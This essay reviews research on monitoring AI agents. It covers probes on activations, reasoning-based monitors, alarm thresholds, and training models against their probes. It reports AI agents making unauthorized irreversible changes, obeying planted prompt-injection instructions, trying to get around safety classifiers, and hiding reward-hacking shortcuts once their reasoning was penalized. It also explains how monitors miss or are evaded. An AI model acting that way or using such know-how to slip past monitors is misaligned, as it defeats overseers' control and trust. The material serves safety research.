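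Agents can also be unpredictable without an attacker. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks, starting each run from a fresh copy of the same database. Every model family sometimes made unauthorized changes that Khurdi classed as irreversible, but no model did so in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with a change that needed a board's approval in 5 of 32 runs. Khurdi restarted each task from the beginning, which leaves more room for variation than restarting from the moment an agent reads a particular text.

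### How the choice forms during reasoning

Jia and colleagues tested when the rest of the choice forms, using states from which some runs complied and others did not. They cut each run's reasoning partway through and let the model continue from the cut four times. If all continuations of one text comply and all continuations of another from the same starting state refuse, the reasoning before the cut has determined the choice. The determined share, D, is the fraction of the within-state variance in compliance that the reasoning before the cut accounts for.

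In banking, D was 0.36 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 after 50% and 0.62 after 70%. The starting state already accounted for 0.66 of the total variance there, which left 0.34 open. The total settled at each point is V + (1 - V)D, so after 30% of the reasoning it was

0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.78

Jia and colleagues report a total of 0.84 after half of the reasoning and 0.87 after 70%. The larger Qwen3-14B settled less evenly, with a D of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.66 at the same three points, so much of its choice formed late.

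A smooth average does not show that each run settles smoothly, because sudden decisions at different times would average out to a gradual rise. For *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and found sudden jumps in confidence. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. But they kept only problems where reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence, which may overrepresent sudden changes.

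*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual process when the same model moved through a grid to reach a goal. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could identify a statement of the choice in the text, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier.

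Both studies forced the model to choose early, which measures its preference at that moment, whereas Jia and colleagues let it finish reasoning, which measures where it is likely to end up. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) also samples continuations, and includes a case where a model is most likely to answer 12 at first but 18 later, so a monitor that read the early odds correctly could still predict the wrong answer.

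The text of the reasoning helps cause the action, rather than merely revealing a choice made earlier. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a history in which a file was locked, along with reasoning written for a version in which it was unlocked. The model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. Changing only the history changed the action in at most two cases. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that a model given reasoning from a different decision favoured the move that matched that reasoning. Steering its activations near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction.

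### Undecided or unread

A monitor can miss a coming action because the agent has not yet chosen it, or because the monitor fails to detect a choice the agent has already made. Resampling can help distinguish these cases by estimating the best score any monitor could reach.

Suppose two runs from the same state have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of complying, given their reasoning so far. If a monitor ranks the first run above the second, the chance that this is right minus the chance that it is wrong is

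q₁(1 - q₂) - q₂(1 - q₁) = q₁ - q₂

The best monitor therefore always ranks the run with the higher probability first. Jia and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the four continuations of each text. The table shows within-state AUROCs for Qwen3-8B in banking, with the estimated limit in the first row.

| What makes the prediction | After 30% of the reasoning | After 50% | After 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
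| Estimated limit for any monitor | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 judging actions in four continuations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 reading the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o reading the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

After 30% of the reasoning, even the best monitor would often be wrong, because many runs could still end in either choice. GPT-4o did no better than chance at that point, so it also missed choices that had already formed.

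In one banking run, the planted instruction told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had been looking for last month's bill and had concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but it had not mentioned a password. Every monitor that read the reasoning scored the danger near zero, yet the original run and all four continuations changed the password. The agent seems to have already chosen to change it, without the monitors detecting that choice. Four continuations cannot prove that the choice was final, since an agent with a 70% chance of complying each time would comply in all four about a quarter of the time.

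Probes did not detect the choice earlier than text classifiers did, although a probe might be expected to help most in such cases. In the first 20% of the reasoning, the probe's within-state AUROC minus the text classifier's ranged from -0.07 to 0.03 across five combinations of model, tasks and attack, and no difference was statistically significant. The probe's good result in the table after 30% of the reasoning was not repeated on Qwen3-14B, where the probe scored 0.57 and the text classifier 0.62.

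These were linear probes on activations averaged over the text so far, and other designs might do better. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens were near chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer. Probes that learned how much weight to give each token could predict it, and on easy questions they did so long before a monitor reading the text could. On harder questions, this advantage mostly disappeared for one of the two models and shrank for the other. The limit in Jia and colleagues' experiment applies to activations as well as text, so even an ideal probe could not beat it.

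The best point to probe a model also depends on the decision being predicted. Esakkiraja and colleagues could decode many tool-call decisions before the model began reasoning. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did no better than a text baseline through the first three quarters of the reasoning. Their AUROCs stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 over that stretch and reached 0.976 only at the end. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found both patterns in the same family of models. Signs that a model would fail to make a needed tool call were already strong at the end of the prompt, while signs of an unnecessary call appeared mainly during the reasoning.

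The layout of the prompt can also produce an early signal. Jia and colleagues trained probes at different positions in the prompt for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. In the normal layout for banking, the tool descriptions come first and the planted instruction usually ends 96% of the way through the prompt. The probe came close to its best performance only at the very end. When they moved the tool descriptions after the newest data, the planted instruction ended 26% of the way through, and the probe came close to its best performance at 30%.

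The remaining 70% consisted largely of tool descriptions, which the model processes before it writes anything, so this gives less warning than it appears to. The new layout also cut compliance from 48% to 29%, so it changed the behaviour that the probe was meant to predict. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a different flaw in tests of this kind. In some of its comparisons, metadata such as prompt length separated attacked cases from clean ones perfectly, without any activations.

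### When a propensity is enough

The main consequence for the dispute over what probes read is that a starting state may determine only how likely an action is. In state B, the agent complies in three runs out of four. The state might represent a plan to comply that the agent sometimes abandons, or it might be an initial condition from which random word choices lead to different outcomes. Either way, the best forecast anyone can make at that moment is a 75% chance of compliance, since no one can recover from the state a choice the agent has not yet made.

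Better interpretation could still improve predictions to the extent that the agent's state already determines its action. Probes and text classifiers trained on other user requests reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 when the agent read the planted instruction, while the estimated limits were 0.83 to 0.99. Understanding the signal might close part of that gap. The weak early forecasts of Raghav and of Fayyazi and colleagues are harder to judge, because neither study compared them with a limit estimated from reruns. If their agents' actions were not yet determined, even a perfect probe might have done little better.

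The monitor that came closest to the limit let the agent continue four times from the current point, and GPT-5 judged whether the resulting tool calls followed a planted instruction. Its performance without interpreting the agent's state supports the view that prediction is enough. It also treats the state literally as an initial condition, by running the system forward. But every check needs four extra continuations and a safe copy of the environment in which to carry out the actions. If that copy differs from the real services, the forecast can be wrong.

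An overseer may need only an agent's propensity to comply when a review costs little compared with the possible harm. Suppose a review costs $5 and always stops a transfer that would lose $1,000. Reviewing a run is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft is above 0.5%. B and C are both above that threshold, so the overseer should review all of their runs. Knowing which runs would comply would save some reviews but wouldn't prevent any more thefts. Developers can also use propensities to compare two agents or decide which tasks require closer supervision.

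The starting state is less useful when an overseer can stop only a few runs and many states have intermediate probabilities of compliance. A quarter of the runs from state C will comply, but the overseer can't tell which ones until the reasoning or the proposed action appears. Waiting for that information still leaves a chance to change the outcome. In banking, about two thirds of the uncertainty left by the starting state remained after 30% of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues suggest reminding the agent of the user's task at that stage, though they did not test this.

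The estimate must also come from the system that the overseer runs. For Qwen3-8B in banking, propensities for the same states with and without reasoning correlated at only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. One test run per task gives little information about a propensity. At the rate Khurdi measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a single run would look safe 84% of the time, but ten independent runs would have about an 82% chance of showing at least one unauthorized change.

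## Turning probe scores into alarms

An overseer who knows an agent's exact chance of causing harm still has to decide how high that chance must be before stepping in. The overseer has to make the same decision about a probe's score, and people who think prediction is enough have to show that the resulting alarms are good. AUROC cannot show this, because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't depend on how rare harmful cases are.

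The actions a monitor looks for can be very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and a monitor catches 80% of the attempts. In a million completions, it would catch 80 of 100 attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag about 50,000 harmless completions, so only about one alarm in 600 would be real. At 0.05%, it would flag about 500 harmless completions, and about one alarm in seven would be real.

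Anyone who claims that a monitor "reliably predicts" harmful actions needs to state the threshold and give error rates measured on cases like those the monitor will be used on. They also need to specify whether a false alarm rate is per token, per call or per task.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The defence covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all of the model's layers at every token of a conversation. Without smoothing, a single stray high score could block a harmless answer, so the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, they replace this with a running average:

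new average = α × new score + (1 - α) × old average

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. This version has to store only one number between tokens.

When the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the system passes the conversation to a larger classifier, a language model that reads the text. It then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Because the probe's alarms only trigger this second check, the probe can raise many more false alarms than users would tolerate. In a one-month trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5%, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language-model classifier on every conversation. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

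*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with entire codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on how a probe combined its token scores.

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
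|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Learned weight for each token | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, highest average in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Averaging probe scores over the whole prompt hides a short request. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 score 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only about 0.001. Taking the highest running average finds the request, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to score high. The researchers chose the last design in the table for further tests. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

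The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini model that judges every prompt. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Someone also has to decide how to weigh false alarms against misses. When Google's researchers set their thresholds, they counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms than for its earlier models to miss fewer harmful requests. Neither choice depends on whether a probe reads representations or dynamics.

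Both systems mainly classify content rather than forecast actions. Google's probes, like those Tsatsos studied, detect harmful requests regardless of what the model does with them. Anthropic's probe comes closer to forecasting. It scores an answer while the model is writing it, and each training label covers the whole conversation, so the probe could have learned to predict harm that had not yet appeared.

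Cunningham and colleagues chose a training method that discourages such predictions. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, which is the correct forecast. The researchers instead multiply the training error at each token t by a weight:

weight at t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

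Here z is the smoothed score. Tokens with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both conversations with almost no penalty.

Unlike systems that judge content, a monitor for intended actions has to raise an alarm before the harm appears. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment and blocks them before the tool call runs. The low error rates of systems that judge content are therefore only weak evidence that probes can forecast what an agent will do.

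### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Let p be the chance of a false alarm at one check, and let n be the number of checks in a harmless task. The chance of no alarm at one check is 1 - p. If the checks are independent, the chance of no alarm at any of them is (1 - p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

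With p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 - 0.599 = 0.401. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would interrupt 40.1% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64.2% of harmless 20-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of ten-step tasks, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

Checks within a task are rarely independent. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm could range from 5%, if each task had either ten false alarms or none, to 50%, if no task had more than one. Raghav's probe fell between the extremes. It raised at least one alarm in 59% of refusing episodes, compared with about 73% expected from independent errors at the same rate over 23 calls.

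Developers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole tasks. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this for text that a separate model scores as it appears. They count a false alarm if a safe output crosses the threshold at any step, then choose a threshold that keeps the share of such outputs below a set limit. On mathematics problems, this simple rule flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate statistical tests caught more of them, but much later.

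### An audit of alarm thresholds

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation monitors for agents still work with a threshold fixed in advance. In one test, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B made ten attempts at each AgentDojo case, which pairs a user's task with an attack. The monitors scored the agent's state at the first step after it read the planted instruction, to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal.

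Gao counted results by case, which might suit a system that retries its tasks. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Many cases contained both kinds of attempt. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases with different user tasks, then kept them fixed.

One probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% threshold it flagged four.

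A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect so few harmful cases. Suppose eight of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92 score below every harmful case. The AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most five harmless cases has to be higher than every harmful score, so it catches nothing harmful. Lowering the threshold enough to catch every harmful case would flag eight harmless ones.

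In Gao's test, the 5% threshold was the second-highest score among the safe attempts in 100 calibration cases. No test attempt, safe or unsafe, scored above it, so two unusually high calibration scores were enough to make the alarm useless.

At the 10% setting, a probe that read only the last token caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. Combining this probe with a monitor that read the text gave a false-alarm rate of 20.0%. Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The thresholds probably failed because the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

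These results come from one small model and one type of attack, and Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases. They also depend on counting ten attempts together. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and set new thresholds, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting fell to 11.8%, based on only 34 safe cases.

Another of Gao's experiments, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, shows that a monitor can improve while its AUROC falls. Training a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse.

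### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% might test a monitor on some harmless cases and set the threshold at the highest score. That threshold may be too low if, by chance, none of those cases scored particularly high. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every test case scored below t. Each case has a 95% chance of scoring below t, so the chance that all m independent cases do is 0.95ᵐ.

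To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

Calibration therefore requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. With 58, the chance of setting the threshold too low is still 5.1%. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the minimum is 29. In a test of web agents, Gao had only 23 such cases. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but no usable threshold could meet the standard at either false-alarm rate, so Gao reported no detection rate.

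Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which limits the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A new harmless case is equally likely to have any rank among m + 1 cases, so it scores highest with probability 1/(m + 1). It therefore takes 19 calibration cases to keep this average to at most 5%. But a developer usually has only one calibration set, and with 19 cases there is a 38% chance that the threshold allows more than 5% false alarms.

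Certifying a lower false-alarm rate requires many more cases. A rate of 0.05% requires about 6,000, which is feasible for a company with millions of conversations. AgentDojo's banking tasks offer only 144 combinations of request and attack. Combinations that share a request are not independent, and neither are reruns of the same task.

Even a certified threshold guarantees nothing about detection. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms.

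### The information ceiling

Activations are attractive partly because they seem to reveal something that the text does not. Gao describes a limit on this advantage. Let O be everything the model has read so far, including its own earlier output, and let A be an activation. For a fixed model, A is the result of a calculation on O:

A = f(O)

The activation A is a function f(O) of the text O, so any alarm rule h(A) that uses the activation is also a rule h(f(O)) that uses the text. The best possible text monitor must therefore be at least as good as the best possible probe. Once O is known, A provides no further information about the outcome Y, so I(Y; A | O) = 0. This holds whether A represents a plan or is only an initial condition.

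Reading the information from the activation can still take much less computation, because the monitored model has already made the pass through a large network needed to calculate f. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

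Real text monitors also fall short of the best possible one. Anthropic writes that its probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't", which may be true of that classifier, but a good enough reader of the same text could in principle find those things too. Anthropic's probe and text classifier made less similar errors than two text classifiers did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the classifier works well.

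Gao measured how much activations add to a text monitor. At the 5% setting, adding them raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% and of upcoming refusals from 61% to 72%. Adding them did not improve results on AgentDojo.

The ceiling applies only if the text monitor receives all of the model's input. It also treats the model as fixed, although an overseer may not know how that model behaves. Seeing the year 2024 in a prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model has a backdoor that responds to it. A probe built from two short texts could detect this in Anthropic's backdoored models. A text rule also exists for those models, but finding it would take examples of the misbehaviour or access to the model. Activations are useful in such cases because they provide evidence about the model itself.

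### Statistical failures and failures of interpretation

The accumulation of false alarms and the 59-case minimum follow from statistics alone, so they would apply to any score with the same error rates, even a perfect reading of a plan. An account of the network's dynamics might predict how long a misleading state lasts, and so how often false alarms come in groups. But developers can measure that grouping directly by counting alarms per task.

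The missed attacks in long prompts were also mostly due to averaging scores over the whole prompt. Google's comparison included two linear probes trained in the same way, and the one that did not average over the whole prompt found nearly all the attacks. Knowing that the signal appears at only a few tokens would have helped, but that could be true of either a representation or an initial condition.

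In Gao's audit, the last-token probe and a monitor that read only the text both raised excess false alarms on the new tasks. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 20.0% at the same setting, slightly worse than the probe's. The problem was therefore not specific to activations. Even if the probe's signal meant something different in the new tasks, understanding it would probably not have prevented the problem. Setting the threshold on harmless cases from the new tasks would have been a more direct solution.

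A correct account might have helped most with the unsafe cases the probes missed. It could not have fixed all of them, because 31 of the 38 also contained a safe attempt. If a safe and an unsafe attempt reached the planted instruction through the same steps, every monitor would have to give both the same score, as in Jia and colleagues' reruns.

Other misses may have happened because a probe detected something that merely accompanies obedience to an attacker, such as the agent's recognition of an attack. Agents that recognize an attack often resist it, so some of the highest scores would go to safe attempts and push the threshold too high. Deception probes that flag harmless fiction make a similar mistake. If developers knew this was the cause, they could add recognized but unsuccessful attacks to the harmless training examples. Gao did not report what the highest-scoring safe attempts had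 in common, so it is unclear whether this happened.

Knowing what a probe reads would also help developers decide when to retest a certified threshold. The number of alarms is a poor guide because it can fall when the agent becomes safer or when the probe stops detecting its harmful actions.

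## Training a model against its probe

Developers can also use a probe to train a model, by penalizing the model whenever the probe scores its activations as harmful or dishonest. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. A probe might detect lies that training on outputs would reward because they look honest to readers. But training can also reduce the penalty by changing the activations the probe reads without changing the model's behaviour, and the probe then no longer works as a monitor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, defends research on the method but does not claim to know whether using it on the most capable models would do more good than harm.

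### When removing the signal removes the action

People who think it matters what a probe reads expect signals the model uses to be harder to disguise than signals that only correlate with the action. Training that removes a signal should remove the action only if the action depends on that signal. They might therefore conclude that a probe on a represented plan withstands training better than a probe on an initial condition.

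That conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument needs the state to be a necessary cause, one without which the action cannot happen, and an initial condition can be such a cause. In the worked example, the system acts exactly when 0.25a + 1.5b is positive. As long as this rule stays the same, any training that lowers a starting state's score to zero or below also prevents the act. A represented plan may not be necessary for the action. If an agent planned to delete a file but also had a habit of deleting files of that type, removing the plan would not save the file.

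Training also changes the weights, so a state that was necessary before training may not be afterwards, at least in the same form. Suppose training changes the rule for a to 0.5a - b and also reverses the sign of b. From the state (-1, -0.5), a moves to 0 and then to 0.5, just as it originally did from (-1, 0.5). The system still acts, but the old probe now scores the starting state at -1 instead of 0.5. A represented plan can change form in the same way, provided the rest of the network can still use it. Editing the original network's activations would not reveal this possibility, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

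Whether a probe reads a representation or dynamics may still affect how hard it is for training to change the state the probe reads. If many later steps use a represented plan, training has to alter all of them together. But an initial condition can also affect many later steps, so the number of steps that depend on a state is a better guide to this difficulty than whether the state represents anything.

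Activation monitors can fail under optimization pressure, but the experiments below suggest that the result depends heavily on how developers use the probe.

### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, trained models to be safer or more honest, using probes as the only training signal. To reduce harmfulness, the researchers trained Mistral 7B and a modified Llama 3 8B, neither of which reliably refused dangerous requests. To improve honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers.

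Some of the probes were linear. The others took a weighted sum of ReLU(Eh + e), where h is the activation, E is a table of weights, and e is a list of offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the boundary between harmful and harmless activations can be curved. The researchers used either a single probe or a group of 16 that flagged a token if any member did.

At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them chosen to invite the bad behaviour. The training objective for a single probe was to minimize

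average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

where z is the probe's score for a token in the answer. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token with a score of -0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at -1 or below adds nothing. With 16 probes, their penalties add up. Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model, and β sets its weight. Because drift compares only outputs, it does not directly penalize a change in how the model encodes something internally.

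In some runs, the researchers kept the probes fixed. In others, they trained the probes further after every change to the model, using its new activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. The table shows the harmfulness of the models' answers to 40 dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best AUROC of a linear probe that the researchers trained from scratch afterwards.

| Probes used in training | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
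|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With fixed probes, the probe penalty fell to zero while the models remained harmful, so the trained models could give harmful answers without scoring high on the original probe. This doesn't show whether the probe had always read a correlate of harmful answers, or had read a cause that training then moved or re-encoded.

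Updating the probes made a large difference. A likely explanation is that an updated probe can still recognize harmful text, so the model's surest way to get a low score is to write something harmless. By the end of training, the updated linear probes had rotated by up to about 90 degrees from where they started. The groups of non-linear probes also reduced harm more than single linear probes did, although the two kinds had detected harmful text about equally well in the original models, so detection accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a probe was in training.

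To test honesty, the researchers used 100 prompts that press a model to contradict the beliefs it states when asked neutrally. When told to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a secret congressional hearing, while the trained model objected that the premise was false. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear ones and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The probes were trained on cases in which a prompt told the model to lie, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of pressure.

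General ability changed little on average. The researchers tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, then chose the safest or most honest version of each model that kept at least 95% of its original average score. The average losses are small partly because of this selection, and some individual scores changed more. The Llama model trained with 16 updated non-linear probes rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in mathematics but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 in instruction following.

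### What the new probes detect

The researchers conclude that oversight still works after the training, because new probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before. For dishonesty, their AUROCs were 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. This seems odd at first, because if training removed the behaviour by removing its cause, there should have been less for a new probe to detect.

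The explanation is that the researchers measured these AUROCs on text that the trained model only had to read, namely labelled texts from datasets and answers written by the original models. A model can recognize harmful writing that it no longer produces. In one case, the trained Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of whether a new probe would give a warning when the trained model was itself about to cause harm. They measure something closer to the content classification that companies already use probes for than to the detection of intended actions.

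A probe trained on instructed lies was never very good on the honesty test's own prompts. Its AUROC was 0.73 for the original Qwen model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

The safer models almost never refused harmful requests openly. They often redirected the request or only appeared to comply, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text such as endlessly repeated phrases. A low harm score could therefore mean that the model could no longer answer such requests coherently. The honest answers, by contrast, remained coherent and relevant.

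The safety was also fragile. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harm score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated non-linear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of the standard Llama 3 8B, which has ordinary safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode a small change to the weights. Whatever produces harmful answers had evidently survived in some form, since harmless conversations brought them back so easily.

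The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 50 steps. Longer or stronger training might produce different results. Updating a probe requires correct labels, which are fairly easy to get for harmful text. Developers who worry about a hidden plan may have no labelled examples of it. A probe updated on the wrong examples could miss the plan even as its scores improved.

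### How the score enters training

Whether a probe still works after training also depends on how its score affects the model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of using the score in Gemma-3-1B, a very small model. In one, the probe only ranked finished answers, and training taught the model to prefer the least toxic of five. This reduced the share of toxic answers from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977. Ranking with a classifier that read the text reduced toxicity slightly more, to 11%, but newly trained probes then had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after ranking with the probe. Training without access to activations can therefore also make a model harder to monitor.

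On the other path, the penalty passed back through a fixed probe to the activations. Toxicity was 35%, compared with 38% after the same training without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while new probes did about as well as before. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also links the original monitor's failure to letting training change the scored activations directly through the probe. After 400 updates to Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. The penalty applied at layer 19, but the original probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so moving a fixed probe to another of those layers would not have solved the problem.

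In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), whether a model became honest depended on the detector's accuracy and on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. Developers can measure or set both without deciding whether the detector reads a representation.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally ran a similar experiment on text. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

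Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the frequency of these terms stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

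If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed openly fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the model by the terms in its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse.

As with fixed probes, the penalized signal fell much further than the behaviour, and the behaviour could occur without the signal. Written reasoning can help determine an action, as the experiments with locked files showed, but a model can work through a shortcut without using words that identify it as one.

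The comparison has limits, because even a better monitor cannot recover words that the model leaves out, although it might still recognize the shortcut from the remaining steps or the solution. When a fixed probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in another form, and researchers with labelled examples can train a new probe to find it. In this respect, activations may be easier to monitor after a mistake in training. But a penalty that passes through a probe also acts directly on the activations, so Google's result is not evidence that activations would stay easier to monitor than written reasoning if a model were trained against its probe. The result also does not show what would happen if developers kept updating the monitor, as the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen did.

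Training can also push in the opposite direction. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. For an attribute of the output, such as whether it takes a shortcut, the total information divides into two parts:

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = I(attribute; reasoning | prompt) + I(output; reasoning | prompt, attribute)

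Each term measures how much the reasoning reveals about the first item once the items after the bar are known. A monitor for shortcuts needs the first term on the right to be large, but the reward applies to the total. The paper argues that no attribute becomes harder to monitor if training only adds relevant information to the reasoning. Without that assumption, a model could explain the rest of its solution in more detail while revealing less about the shortcut.
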